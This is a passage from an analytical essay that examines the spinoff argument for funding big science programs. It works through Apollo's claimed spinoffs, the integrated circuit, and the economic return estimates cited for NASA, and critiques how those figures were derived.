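# The spinoff argument for big science programs and its critics

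## What a spinoff argument claims and what it must show

Big science is research that needs such large instruments, staff and budgets that usually only governments can fund it. Its programs aim at results that are distant, uncertain or of no obvious practical use. A spinoff is a useful technology, product or skill that such a program produces without aiming to. The spinoff argument is that these by-products are a reason to fund the program. Supporters of the Apollo program, particle accelerators, fusion research and the Human Genome Project have all used it, and people now make a similar argument for long-term research into the inner workings of neural networks.

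Software for medical scanners is a typical case. Particle physicists needed programs that could recognise patterns in the output of their detectors, and engineers later drew on those programs to build computer-aided tomography (CAT) scanners. Webre (1988) discussed this case and several others in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, written for the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office when the US Congress had to decide whether to build the particle accelerator, which would be 53 miles around. He accepted that a few government programs had produced by-products whose economic effect was far greater than that of the program itself, and his main examples were computers and integrated circuits. But he added that most government research programs produce few such by-products or none.

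Scientists have an understandable reason to talk about spinoffs. *The Temptation of Spinoffs*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that a particle physicist speaking to astronomers will mention the results astronomers can use, and suggests that the same habit leads physicists to offer the public improvements in consumer goods. But people in a public debate want something closer to a cost-benefit analysis, which would explain why we should do this rather than something else, and a list of gadgets does not supply one.

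The argument has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, by-products offset part of the program's cost. If a program costs $10 billion and yields by-products worth $1 billion, its goal has to be worth only $9 billion to justify the spending. In the strong form, by-products alone justify the program, so even a taxpayer who cares nothing for the goal should support it. The by-products would then have to be worth the full $10 billion. The weak form is much easier to defend, but it affects whether a program is worthwhile only when the goal is worth slightly less than the program costs. That is hard to establish, because nobody has a reliable way to put a dollar value on a goal such as finding a new particle.

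Both forms concern a particular program, so evidence about science in general does not easily apply to them. Webre thought that Congress might reasonably expect a whole field, or science as a whole, to bring the nation net benefits, but that the chance of any single project doing so was quite small. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a study for a House of Representatives task force, similarly warns that economists who calculate returns on research measure the average return on all past research spending by governments or firms, which is little guide to a legislature deciding on the next increment.

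### What does not count as a spinoff

Advocates often count other benefits together with spinoffs, including the program's goal, which is the result the government set it up to reach. If fusion reactors one day supply electricity, fusion research will have reached its goal, not produced a spinoff. Webre lists four reasons for supporting basic research given by Leon Lederman, who directed Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago: it adds to general knowledge, it recruits and trains scientists, its findings may eventually have practical uses, and solving its problems produces collateral knowledge and instruments that are useful elsewhere. Only the last is a spinoff argument. These by-products, like the training of scientists, do not depend on what the experiments find.

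Training people is also a separate benefit. *The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007) reviewed several decades of studies and identified seven channels through which research benefits an economy. It lists the supply of skilled graduates separately from the creation of new instruments and methods. The boundary is not sharp, since a spinoff can be a skill. A manufacturing technique that a supplier learns from a contract is a spinoff, while the education of doctoral students is training. Webre remarked in a footnote that training may be the largest spinoff of pure research, but he also gave a good reason to keep the two apart. Most good research projects presumably train students, so training is a weak reason to prefer one project over another unless one trains more people for the same money. Particle physics did badly by that test. In 1988 it received 6.6 percent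 of federal spending on basic science and had about 0.6 percent of the doctoral students.

The remaining item is the stimulus from government spending of any kind. When an agency pays a contractor, the contractor pays workers and suppliers, who spend the money again. Webre observed that this stimulus would be roughly the same whether the government built a highway or a particle accelerator. Economists use two tools to measure it, and both appear in claims about the returns on science.

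An input-output model uses a table to trace how spending in one industry becomes output, wages and jobs in others. Each column lists what an industry buys from every other industry to produce one dollar of its own output. If a laboratory orders $100 million of magnets, the magnet makers buy cable and steel, the cable makers buy copper, and so on. Each round of spending is smaller than the last because some of the money leaves the area. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2019) gives the example of a bakery that buys its eggs locally and its cake boxes from elsewhere. If A is the table and f the initial order, total output is f + Af + A²f + …, which sums to (I − A)⁻¹f. If every industry spent 30 cents of each dollar on local suppliers, the sum would be 1/(1 − 0.3), or about $1.43 of output for each dollar of orders. Analysts can also add the "induced" effect of employees spending their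 wages. In *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, Bess and Ambargis (2011) explain the assumptions behind BEA's own model: prices stay fixed, firms can find all the workers and materials they need, and a firm that doubles its output doubles all its inputs. Many of these assumptions can inflate the result, so many analysts treat it as an upper bound. The tables also go out of date. BEA currently builds its multipliers from national tables for 2017 and regional data for 2024.

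A fiscal multiplier is the extra economic output that follows one extra dollar of government spending, usually across a whole national economy. Bess and Ambargis trace the idea to Richard Kahn's work of 1931. It also relies on shrinking rounds of spending. If people spend 50 cents of each extra dollar they receive on domestic goods, the textbook multiplier is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Economists estimate actual multipliers from data on how output, income and consumption move together, and they make assumptions about how households change their work and saving when their income changes. Many of their models also allow for scarcity, which input-output models leave out. When few workers and factories are idle, new public spending pushes up wages and prices and draws people away from other work. This lowers the multiplier, which can fall below 1, so that a dollar of public spending adds less than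 a dollar to output. Fiscal and input-output multipliers tend to agree when the economy has plenty of spare capacity.

Neither tool measures spinoffs. The results depend on how much a program spends and whom it pays, so a program that invented nothing would give the same stimulus as one that placed the same orders and led to the CAT scanner. Input-output results also do not show what the public gave up. Bess and Ambargis cite a 1993 paper in which Mills pointed out that regional models of this type contain no budget constraint for governments and no role for government debt. The estimate of a program's benefits therefore does not account for the taxes that pay for it.

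### Four questions

A spinoff argument rests on the list of technologies a program produced, leaving aside its goal, the training it provided and its economic stimulus. To put a value on those technologies, the argument must show whether and when each would have been developed without the program, how much of each is due to the program, whether the benefits are net of costs, and how much it would have cost to fund each technology directly.

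The counterfactual question is what would have happened without the program, and the answer is more often a date than a yes or no. The economist Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked top research executives at a sample of large US firms about the new products and processes their firms had brought to market between 1975 and 1985. He asked what proportion could not have been developed, without substantial delay, in the absence of academic research from the preceding 15 years. The answer was about 11 percent of products and 9 percent of processes. These are opinions, and Martin and Tang caution that research managers may be biased or have incomplete knowledge. Mansfield was also studying academic research in general, so his percentages cannot be applied to any one large program. His wording is useful because it makes delay the thing to measure. Webre reasoned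 similarly about the superconducting magnets that Fermilab developed for its Tevatron accelerator, a technology that manufacturers later used in magnetic resonance imaging machines. He thought superconductors might have found commercial uses anyway, but he credited Fermilab with speeding up the process and bearing the initial cost of research and development.

Attribution is the share of a technology's value that an analyst credits to one program among several contributors. Martin and Tang describe how uncertainty grows as an analyst tries to establish what share of a social benefit comes from a particular innovation, what share of that innovation comes from a particular technical development, and what share of that development comes from a particular piece of research. If each share were one half, the research would be credited with one eighth of the benefit. Webre gives the example of solid-state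 electronics, which would be impossible without quantum mechanics but also needed other contributions. When several contributors are each indispensable and each claims the whole value, the claims add up to several times the value that exists.

Benefits also have to be net of costs, which include more than the program's own budget. Research results are expensive to use as well as to discover, as Webre noted, because a firm needs highly educated staff to apply them, and development accounts for roughly two-thirds of all spending on research and development. In the traditional method for judging public research programs, as the US standards agency NIST describes it, economists add up the public and private investment over time and compare the total with the new economic surplus that the investment generates. Sales figures do not meet this standard, because a supplier's extra sales may be sales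 that its competitors lost. This raises the question of additionality, the degree to which sales or jobs that analysts credit to a program are new to the economy and not moved from other firms.

The cost of developing a by-product directly matters because the public could have had it without the program. Webre granted that having so many highly trained people work on hard technical problems makes valuable discoveries more likely, but added that spending a similar amount on other technological research might also produce substantial advances. His point concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money or people. The NIST Advanced Technology Program used a comparable test in choosing investments, looking for projects with a high return to society that would otherwise be underfunded or delayed. A by-product that private firms were already about to develop fails such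 a test, however well it sells.

All four questions are hard to answer even about the past. An advocate who asks for money before a program starts has to answer them about technologies not yet invented. The Office of Technology Assessment found no reliable formula relating future research spending to economic benefits.

### Steinmueller's two measures

In May 1986 Fermilab invited its industrial partners to a discussion, published as *Roundtable on Science, Economics and Public Policy* (1986). One speaker, Norman Metzger, doubted that economists could quantify the benefits of particle physics. W. Edward Steinmueller, a Stanford economist, agreed that no single number could express what the field contributes to national output, but disagreed that anecdotes were enough. Without some sense of magnitude, he said, the listener will always ask, "Well, is this significant?"

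Steinmueller reported that American economists had never systematically examined particle physics. He and his colleagues hypothesized that the research process, with its demand for better equipment, produces economic effects sooner than the discoveries do. He proposed two measures for valuing those effects, each suited to a detailed study of one technology.

His preferred measure for a new or improved product was consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have paid for it minus what they did pay. On a graph of price against quantity, it is the area below the demand curve and above the price. If the product would not exist without the research, the whole area may count as the benefit. If the research only improved the product, the benefit is the increase in that area.

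Suppose a firm sells 1,000 vacuum pumps a year at $10,000 each, and work for an accelerator laboratory teaches it to make them more cheaply. The price drops to $8,000 and sales rise to 1,200. The original buyers save $2,000 each, or $2 million in all. The 200 new buyers valued the pump at between $8,000 and $10,000, so if the demand curve is a straight line, they gain an average of $1,000 each, or $200,000 in all. Buyers' surplus therefore grows by $2.2 million a year. But the firm's revenue falls from $10 million to $9.6 million, so a study that measured the benefit by sales revenue would record a loss.

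Steinmueller acknowledged that the method requires the analyst to know the demand for the product and how buyers value improvements in it, and to decide how much of the surplus to credit to federal research and how much to private research. This takes detailed information from industry on each product. In *A Quality-Adjusted Cost Index for Estimating Future Consumer Surplus from Innovation*, Austin and Macauley later described a way to estimate the surplus from an innovation in advance, and applied it to new space technology.

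The other measure, which Steinmueller called somewhat simpler, estimates the value of having a product sooner. He had already used it on federal research into communications satellites, which many people believed had brought commercial satellites into use sooner. The analyst compares the product's actual stream of revenue with the same stream starting later, as it would have without the research. Present value is what a future sum is worth today after discounting at an interest rate, so the earlier stream has the higher present value, and the difference is the contribution of the research. The calculation includes a counterfactual, but the analyst must still judge how long the delay would have been. David, Mowery and Steinmueller pursued the subject further in an article on the same case, *Analysing The Economic Payoffs From Basic Research*.

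### A worked example

Take an invented program that costs $10 billion and yields one by-product, worth $200 million a year for 20 years after the costs of developing and using it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the whole $10 billion fall at the start and the first $200 million arrive a year later. An advocate who just adds up the years will announce $4 billion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of the stream is

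$200 million × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $2.49 billion,

or about a quarter of the program's cost. This is the right figure only if the by-product would never have existed otherwise.

Now suppose that it would have appeared five years later without the program. The same 20 payments would each be delayed by five years, so their present value would be $2.49 billion divided by 1.05⁵, or about $1.95 billion. The program's contribution is the difference, about $540 million. If other contributors deserve half the credit for the earlier arrival, the program's part is $270 million, less than 3 percent of what it cost. Halving is fair if, say, a private firm's development money also helped to bring the date forward, but not if the analyst has established that the program made the whole five-year difference by itself.

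These figures depend on the discount rate, since a higher rate lowers the value of the by-product and raises the value of getting it early.

| Discount rate | By-product would never have come | By-product came five years early | Five years early, half attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.98 billion | $410 million | $200 million |
| 5% | $2.49 billion | $540 million | $270 million |
| 7% | $2.12 billion | $610 million | $300 million |

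The calculation also assumes that a product that arrives five years early becomes obsolete five years early. If it would have gone out of use on the same date either way, the program adds five full years of benefit, worth about $870 million at a 5 percent discount rate. The strong form of the argument fails under all of these variations. To repay the $10 billion by itself, the by-product would have to be worth about $800 million a year if it would never have come otherwise, about $3.7 billion a year if the program brought it forward by five years, and twice that if only half the benefit is attributed to the program.

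The figure shrinks further if the by-product could have been developed directly. If a dedicated $100 million project would have produced the same by-product at the same time, the by-product justifies at most $100 million of the program, however much its users value it, because the government could have had it for that amount. The goal would still have to be worth $9.9 billion. An advocate can reply that nobody would have known to commission the $100 million project. This is a fair answer for some by-products, and the 4gravitons blogger observes that the big ones tend to be extremely unpredictable. The reply is much weaker for by-products that the advocate names when asking for the money, since anyone who can name a technology can also ask what it would cost to develop it alone.

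## Apollo: the products credited to the moon program

Apollo, run by the US space agency NASA, first landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 and last did so in 1972. In the mid-1960s, NASA received about 4 percent of federal spending. In *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight*, Steven Dick (2015), a former NASA chief historian, remarks that most people who think about the effects of space exploration at all think first of spinoffs. NASA commissioned the studies in the volume, but several are sceptical of the agency's claims.

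### How a product gets on the list

NASA began trying to spread its technology before any Apollo spacecraft flew. Under a 1958 mandate from Congress, it created a Technology Utilization Program in 1962, with an office at each field center, and announced available technology in a publication called *Tech Briefs*. When commercial products began to appear, managers thought of presenting an annual report at congressional budget hearings. They published black-and-white reports in 1973 and 1974. In 1976 they launched a colour magazine, *Spinoff*, which has appeared every year since. In its own history of *Spinoff*, NASA lists the magazine's first purpose as being "a convincing justification for the continued expenditure of NASA funds".

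The timing was related to NASA's budget, which peaked in 1965 and fell steeply as Apollo wound down. According to The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About*, members of the House Committee on Science and Technology thought that NASA's leaders were doing too little to publicise the practical uses of their work. Bob Casey, a congressman from Texas, told them to get involved in problems such as waste treatment, and the 56 items in the first *Spinoff* included a sewage plant based on work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Jim Bridenstine, who ran NASA at the landing's fiftieth anniversary, said that the agency puts the magazine together "really for the Hill", meaning Congress. This purpose affects which entries appear, though it does not make them false. The magazine's writers look for companies that succeeded with NASA technology and have little reason to follow up those that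 failed.

NASA defines a spinoff as a product that is on the market, incorporates NASA technology or know-how, and benefits the public. The definition does not depend on whether the product would have appeared anyway, or on how much of it is due to NASA. Daniel Lockney, an executive in the technology transfer program, told The American Scholar that the agency has usually made a component or an improvement rather than a whole device, and asked, "how much credit can we take for it?" A spinoff also does not have to be a by-product. Memory foam, for example, came from a NASA contract to improve cushioning and crash protection in aircraft seats, not from the moon program. Aeronautics is one of NASA's jobs, so safer seats were the goal of that work, and only the mattresses and pillows are by-products.

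For Dick's volume, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge looked up what had become of the six medical items among the 45 examples in the 1996 edition about ten years later. One was a device that measures the stiffness of arm and leg bones by vibrating them. NASA and Stanford University had developed it because astronauts lose calcium from their bones in orbit. The device works and some researchers use it, but X-ray and ultrasound methods remained more common. NASA used those methods instead of its own device when it studied astronauts' bone loss on a space shuttle flight in 2001. Bainbridge concluded that by NASA's definition the device was not yet a spinoff. Two machines for testing patients' sense of balance had done better. Their manufacturer was still selling them, and a NASA grant had supported their initial development, with later support from the National Institutes of Health.

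### Tang, Teflon and Velcro

The three products most often credited to NASA all came from elsewhere, as NASA has explained on its website. Teflon, the non-stick plastic, came out of a DuPont laboratory in 1938. Velcro is a Swiss invention of the 1940s. General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957 and was selling it in supermarkets by 1959, two years before President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing.

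NASA did use Tang, Teflon and Velcro. John Glenn took Tang into orbit in February 1962 to test whether astronauts could eat and drink there. Engineers put Teflon in heat shields, space suits and cargo hold liners, and Apollo crews used Velcro to keep their equipment from floating away. Tang had not sold well before Glenn's flight, so many customers probably first heard of it as something astronauts drank and could naturally have assumed it was made for them. The American Scholar suggests that people also believe the story because it is easy to understand, since Tang is the same product on Earth and in space. Most actual transfers are much harder to follow. In one, a diver who wanted to identify individual whale sharks by their spots adapted an algorithm that astronomers had used to map stars in Hubble Space Telescope images.

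Other mistaken credits began with a real connection. Black & Decker showed the first cordless power tool in 1961. A few years later it designed a wrench for NASA's Gemini flights that would not spin the astronaut along with the bolt, and then a cordless drill for taking samples of the Moon. People who retell the story tend to leave out the 1961 date. Barcodes and smoke detectors have been mistakenly credited to NASA in the same way. NASA developed a type of barcode that could withstand harsh environments, and a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity for its Skylab space station.

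Some products do owe something to Apollo, and *Giant Leaps in Innovation* (Bandari, 2019), an article for the American Institute of Physics, gives several. The Teflon-coated glass-fibre fabric that NASA developed for its space suits now covers about 140 buildings, including a stadium in Qatar. Black & Decker reduced the power used by the lunar drill's motor and later drew on this work for the Dustbuster, a small cordless vacuum cleaner. Small, bright lamps for Apollo and Skylab led to illuminated exit signs. In the first two cases NASA's contractors combined or improved things that already existed, so without Apollo, similar products would probably have come later or been somewhat worse. How much later is unknown, and none of these products is obviously worth a noticeable fraction of what Apollo cost.

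### The integrated circuit

The integrated circuit is a much stronger candidate, because so much of the modern economy depends on it. It combines transistors, other components and the connections between them on a single piece of silicon. Before it, workers soldered components together by hand, and a bad joint could make a circuit fail. Andrew Butrica studied NASA's part in the integrated circuit's history for Dick's volume.

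Private firms, not Apollo, paid for the invention of the integrated circuit and owned the patents. Geoffrey Dummer, who worked at a British government radar laboratory, described the idea in a talk in Washington in May 1952, but his government lost interest after a contractor had built a model. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments arrived at a similar idea in July 1958 and had a working circuit by September. His version needed separate gold wires between the components, which made it hard to scale up. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor replaced the wires with fine metal lines on the surface of the silicon, and Fairchild applied for a patent in July 1959, almost two years before Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the moon.

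Public money for electronics was plentiful, and most of it was military. The Navy spent almost $5 million on automating the assembly of circuits from stacked ceramic wafers, and the Army spent $26 million between 1958 and 1963 on a successor that the integrated circuit soon made obsolete. The Defense Department also put about $50 million into the semiconductor industry between 1952 and 1964, most of it to improve production.

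The claim for Apollo therefore has to rest on NASA's purchases. In 1962 an integrated circuit cost $100 in small lots and $50 in larger ones, and few civilian customers would pay that much. Designers of missiles and spacecraft were willing to, because they cared more about weight and reliability than about price. The argument is that their orders kept manufacturers in business while the manufacturers learned to make circuits cheaply. By 1975 the price had fallen to 80 cents.

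NASA's largest need for integrated circuits was in the Apollo guidance computer, which navigated the spacecraft. A 1965 NASA review put the number in use for it at 150,000, which must be a total for the whole project, since a single computer held only a few thousand. The Air Force was buying them for Minuteman II, a nuclear missile, and in 1962 Texas Instruments won a large contract to design and build a family of 22 special circuits for it.

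It is difficult to say what share of early output went to Apollo. One estimate that Butrica cites has the Defense Department buying every integrated circuit sold in 1962, 94 percent in 1963, 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968. This estimate probably counts NASA's orders together with the military's, since Fairchild had been selling circuits to NASA since 1961. Butrica also reports that 4.5 million circuits were shipped in 1963. Apollo's 150,000 would be about 3 percent of that even if NASA had bought them all in one year. But the 4.5 million figure looks doubtful too, because at the 1962 bulk price that many circuits would have cost $225 million, more than half of what the whole semiconductor industry sold in 1959. Apollo's share was probably well above 3 percent, but these numbers don't show by how much. It seems safe to say that the government was almost the only customer until about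 1963, and that a good part of its demand came from a missile the Air Force would have built without Apollo.

Butrica accepts that NASA's orders would have had a larger effect in so small a market, but points out that commercial orders soon far exceeded them and that the Minuteman II program was buying circuits at nearly the same time. He also questions whether the two main manufacturers needed the help, since both were already selling transistors at a profit, and thinks the industry lacked customers instead. He draws on the historians Christophe Lécuyer and Leslie Berlin, who trace the commercial success of the integrated circuit to Noyce's decision to price some circuits below the cost of the separate components they replaced, and even below what it cost Fairchild to make them. Butrica takes this account to rule out any effect of NASA's purchases on the commercial market, which seems to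 us a stronger claim than his evidence supports. A firm that sells below cost is usually betting that its costs will fall as it makes more, and NASA's orders had given Fairchild some of its experience in making circuits.

NASA also researched how to manufacture circuits, because it had trouble getting good ones. In the 1960s only about 10 percent of the circuits on a finished silicon wafer were fit for use in aerospace. By 1964 the agency was spending more on integrated-circuit research than the Army or the Navy, though less than the Air Force. Its Electronics Research Center developed ways of cutting wafers into chips and of finding leaks in their packaging. Butrica found it almost impossible to show that manufacturers adopted these methods.

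He tries a thought experiment instead. NASA closed the center in 1970, and in May 1971 it lost a Mariner spacecraft worth about $60 million because a $5 integrated circuit failed. Other faults followed, and one forced NASA to replace some 3,000 circuits at a cost of about $4 million. These failures may show that the center had been useful to NASA, although loose gold flakes in electronic parts had already delayed the agency's Ranger Moon probes in 1963, before the center was operating. They have little bearing on whether the center was useful to anyone else, as a spinoff claim requires.

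### Mostly earlier, seldom new

The same difficulty comes up with other technologies. In 1970 NASA hired the Denver Research Institute to find out what the agency had contributed to technical progress. Most earlier studies had started from a NASA invention and traced its effects. In *Mission-Oriented R & D and the Advancement of Technology*, Robbins, Kelley and Elliott (1972) started instead from twelve fields, including integrated circuits, heat-resistant metals, cryogenics (the technology of very low temperatures) and telemetry (the transmission of measurements from a distance). They asked recognised leaders in each field to name its major developments over the past decade, then interviewed senior NASA staff and searched the technical literature for anything the agency had contributed to those developments.

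Incremental advances were the most common kind of contribution, followed by work that consolidated existing knowledge. Major step-changes were relatively infrequent. In most cases, NASA made an advance happen earlier than it otherwise would have. Advances that probably would not have happened at all without NASA were most common in the fields closest to its missions, such as cryogenics and telemetry. More than half of the contributions had been put to military or aerospace use, and almost a quarter to commercial use. The researchers rated the economic impact as moderate and the direct social impact as low.

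Even this may be generous. Robbins and colleagues picked fields in which NASA had been active, and they relied partly on NASA's own staff to identify what it had contributed. Credit was also hard to divide. Manufacturers could not fit several layers of wiring on a chip until they had learned to deposit insulating layers without flaws. NASA was one of several contributors to that technique, and the researchers thought it difficult, if not impossible, to say exactly how much of the benefit was due to any one of them. But their study supports a broader claim than *Spinoff* does. Only a small fraction of the contributions that advanced a field found a direct use outside aerospace, so a catalogue of products will miss most of what NASA did for technology.

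A German study reached a harsher conclusion in 1990. Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues used patents to trace technology from space research into other industries, and they found a very low rate of spinoff from highly specialised space projects. They could very rarely identify a technology that came exclusively from space research and spread to an unrelated sector. Usually both the source and the later uses had several purposes, within and outside space technology. They also noted that many of the standard examples dated from the research boom of the 1960s. These results fit the Denver findings reasonably well, but patents are an imperfect record of where an idea came from. NASA supported the work in both of Bainbridge's medical cases, but its grant is mentioned only in the Stanford patent for the bone device, not in the patents for the balance machines.

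### The Chapman study and ten cents on the dollar

None of this work put a dollar value on the products. In 1989 the Chapman Research Group tried to do so in a study for NASA. According to the announcement *Study Identifies Economic Benefits from NASA Technology Spinoffs* (unitex, 1989), the researchers contacted more than 400 companies about the technologies that *Spinoff* had reported between 1978 and 1986. They could quantify the contribution to sales or savings in 259 cases. The total was $21.3 billion in sales and $315 million in savings, along with an estimated 350,000 jobs and $356 million in federal corporate income tax.

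John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, examined the breakdown of this total in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (1995). According to Pike, the Chapman researchers attributed only about $5 billion to products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology, including $1.6 billion for medical instruments. The other $16 billion came from cases in which NASA's technology had contributed anywhere from a small to a large percentage of the sales. More than $10 billion of that was additional sales of commercial aircraft.

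Pike then compared the $5 billion with NASA's budget for the same years, about $55 billion, and concluded that the agency had returned ten cents on the dollar. He was replying to supporters who claimed returns such as 7 to 1, a kind of figure that comes from economic models rather than from adding up products. His calculation is easy to repeat with higher estimates of the benefit.

| Sales and savings counted | Amount | Per dollar of NASA's budget |
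|---|---|---|
| Products that would not otherwise exist | $5 billion | 9 cents |
| All cases except commercial aircraft | about $11 billion | 20 cents |
| All cases | nearly $22 billion | 39 cents |

So even if NASA deserved full credit for every sale in the study, the sales would not cover the budget. This is a fairly convincing reply to the strong form of the spinoff argument. But the ten cents does not measure NASA's return, for several reasons.

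Pike compares sales with spending, but sales are not a benefit in themselves, because the companies had to pay for labour and materials that could have gone into other products. The tax figure gives an idea of how far sales exceeded profits. The federal corporate rate was 46 percent for most of those years, so $356 million in tax would correspond to taxable profits of about $770 million, or less than 4 percent of the sales. But sales also leave out consumer surplus, which could be large for a medical instrument. The true benefit might be well below or well above $5 billion, and the Chapman figures are not enough to determine which.

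The costs and benefits cover different periods too. Some of the products that *Spinoff* reported between 1978 and 1986 came from research done in the 1960s and early 1970s, whose cost is not in the $55 billion, and products that sold well presumably kept selling after the study ended. The study is also incomplete. According to *NASA technology*, a summary of their report, the Chapman researchers recognised that *Spinoff* leaves out some known examples, and they planned a further study of an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 applications. But if *Spinoff* tends to pick the best cases, the missing ones are probably worth much less on average.

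Pike is also stricter with space than with aeronautics. He compares the $10 billion in aircraft sales with the $2.5 billion that NASA spent on aeronautical research and calls this a 4-to-1 payoff. That gives NASA full credit for the sales, although according to the Chapman researchers it had only contributed to them. His explanation for the contrast is still plausible. NASA's aeronautical research aims to improve commercial products, while much of its space engineering is too specialised for anyone else to use.

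The largest omission in Pike's calculation is the value of the missions. It charges the whole budget to the spinoffs, as if the space shuttle, the planetary probes and the scientific satellites had been worth nothing. That is appropriate when the question is whether spinoffs alone can pay for the space program. In the weak form of the argument, if the $5 billion were all net benefit, the missions of those nine years would have had to be worth about $50 billion instead of $55 billion to justify the budget. The Tauri Group, in a 2013 report for NASA that Bandari cites, estimated the return from spinoffs at between $100 million and $1 billion a year. The $5 billion is of similar size, at about $560 million a year before adjusting for inflation. Both estimates cover all of NASA, and neither separates out Apollo's share.

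## Apollo: estimates of the economic return on space spending

Supporters of NASA have often quoted returns far above Pike's ten cents, most famously $7 and $23 for every dollar spent. Both figures go back to studies from the 1970s. These studies started from the growth of the whole US economy, estimated how much of it came from research and development (R&D), and credited part of that to NASA.

Economists call this method growth accounting, and Robert Solow did the pioneering work on it. Output grows partly because a country has more workers and more machines. The economist subtracts the growth that these explain and treats the remainder, or residual, as the result of better technology. In its usual form the residual γ is

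γ = ΔX/X − α(ΔL/L) − (1 − α)(ΔK/K),

where X is output, L is labour, K is capital and α is labour's share of income. Suppose that output grows by 4 percent in a year, labour by 1.5 percent and capital by 4 percent, and that labour's share is 0.7. The residual is then 4 − 1.05 − 1.2, or 1.75 percent. It also contains every other influence that the economist has left out, such as better management.

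### Seven to one

The Midwest Research Institute produced the first estimate of this kind for NASA in 1971. According to Hertzfeld's critical review from the mid-1980s, *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, the institute's researchers took the residual, allowed for changes in population, education, health, working hours and economies of scale, and credited all the growth still unexplained to R&D. They then fitted a straight line relating those gains to past R&D spending. They estimated that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, which is about 7 to 1, or 33 percent a year.

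The researchers estimated the return on all American R&D, public and private, and gave NASA a share of the gains in proportion to its share of the spending. They did not measure the effect of NASA's own R&D. Let G be the total gain from R&D, R the total spent on it, and N the part that NASA spent. NASA's gain is then G × N/R, and dividing by N gives a return of G/R, which is the average return on all American R&D. Apart from differences in timing, the same method would give a return of 7 to 1 for any other organization that spent money on R&D, such as a weapons laboratory or a soap company.

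Pike complained that economists had assumed an average return for NASA and that advocates then presented it as a finding. He pointed out that private firms choose only projects that they expect to earn about 20 percent, whereas governments set R&D budgets for many other reasons. He added that one could just as easily assume a return of zero, since otherwise private firms would do the research themselves. His objection to using the average is sound, but the argument for zero goes too far, because firms also neglect research whose benefits would go mostly to other people.

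Other choices in the study affect the estimate in opposite directions. The researchers assumed that each year's R&D stops yielding benefits after 18 years, which Hertzfeld thought unrealistic because later research builds on earlier knowledge. The $7 also seems to be an undiscounted total. If it arrived in equal amounts over 18 years, it would be worth about $4.50 at a discount rate of 5 percent. The researchers were more cautious than many of the people who quoted them. In a *National Journal* passage reproduced in *NASA's Economic Impact* (Cowing, 2010), they described themselves as "as yet, unable to fully measure" the economic impact of the technology accumulated on the way to the moon.

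### Twenty-three to one

Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, tried to measure NASA's effect separately, so Pike's complaint does not apply to him. Evans worked for Chase Econometric Associates, a forecasting firm under contract to NASA. He calculated the residual for each year from 1960 to 1974 and tested whether it was related to NASA's R&D as a share of gross national product (GNP, the country's total output), other R&D as a share of GNP, the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and how fully the economy was using its capacity. He allowed several years between the spending and the gains. The coefficient was 0.426 for NASA's R&D and 0.074 for other R&D, so a dollar spent by NASA seemed to raise productivity almost six times as much as a dollar of other R&D.

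Evans calculated from these coefficients that an extra $1 billion of NASA R&D in 1975 alone would make GNP $4.26 billion higher in 1984 and in every later year. This is a return of 43 percent a year, or 38 percent if the gains stop after 1984.

To estimate the wider effects, Evans put this relationship into Chase's computer model of the US economy and simulated NASA spending an extra $1 billion, in 1958 dollars, every year from 1975 to 1984. In the model, this raised GNP in 1984 by $23.3 billion. The ratio "23 to 1" comes from this result, but Evans did not present it as NASA's return. It compares the gain in 1984 with one year's extra spending, although NASA would have spent an extra $10 billion by then. Hertzfeld added up the gains over all ten years and got $83 billion, or a little more than 8 to 1.

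Even the lower ratio depends on how many years of gains the analyst counts. Evans assumed that the gains never fade and expected the difference in GNP to keep growing by about $5 billion a year after 1984. The following totals come from his yearly figures.

| Counting from 1975 to | Extra GNP | Extra NASA spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $12 billion | $5 billion | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1984 | $84 billion | $10 billion | 8.4 to 1 |
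| 1986 | about $145 billion | $12 billion | about 12 to 1 |

Some of the extra GNP is also ordinary stimulus. The model shows gains of $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion in the first two years, before any new technology could affect output, and Evans acknowledged that other government purchases of goods and services would have about the same effect. If the stimulus stayed near $2 billion a year, it would account for about $20 billion of the $84 billion. In a separate exercise, Evans moved $1 billion (in 1971 dollars) to NASA from other federal programs, keeping total federal spending the same. Real GNP in 1975 did not change, though manufacturing gained about 20,000 jobs.

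The rest of the gain depends on the 0.426 figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Evans had only 15 years of data, during which NASA's budget rose steeply once and then fell. American productivity grew quickly in the 1960s and had recently declined for the first time since the war. Any other cause of that slowdown could look like an effect of NASA's shrinking budget. Hertzfeld suspected that the equation had picked up a coincidence with the business cycle. He also noted that NASA's R&D was about 0.25 percent of GNP, less than the margin of error in measuring GNP.

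The estimate also looks too large. If each dollar of NASA R&D permanently adds $4.26 to annual GNP, an agency that spends 0.25 percent of GNP on R&D every year adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth. That is nearly half of the 2.4 percent a year at which Chase expected labour productivity to grow in the early 1980s without any increase in NASA's R&D. So large an effect seems unlikely from one agency with about a tenth of the nation's R&D spending, especially when the Denver researchers found that most of NASA's contributions were incremental.

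Evans ran sixty versions of the equation in reply to critics who had questioned his choice of variables. He reported that the NASA coefficient stayed similar in what he called the "least favorable" case, which combined all the changes they had suggested. Hertzfeld thought Chase had not properly documented why it preferred one of the sixty equations, and he noted that some coefficients in the preferred version were only marginally significant. Running many versions can show that a correlation does not depend on one choice of variables, but all sixty cover the same 15 years, so they cannot show that NASA caused the growth.

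### The 1977 audit and a second attempt

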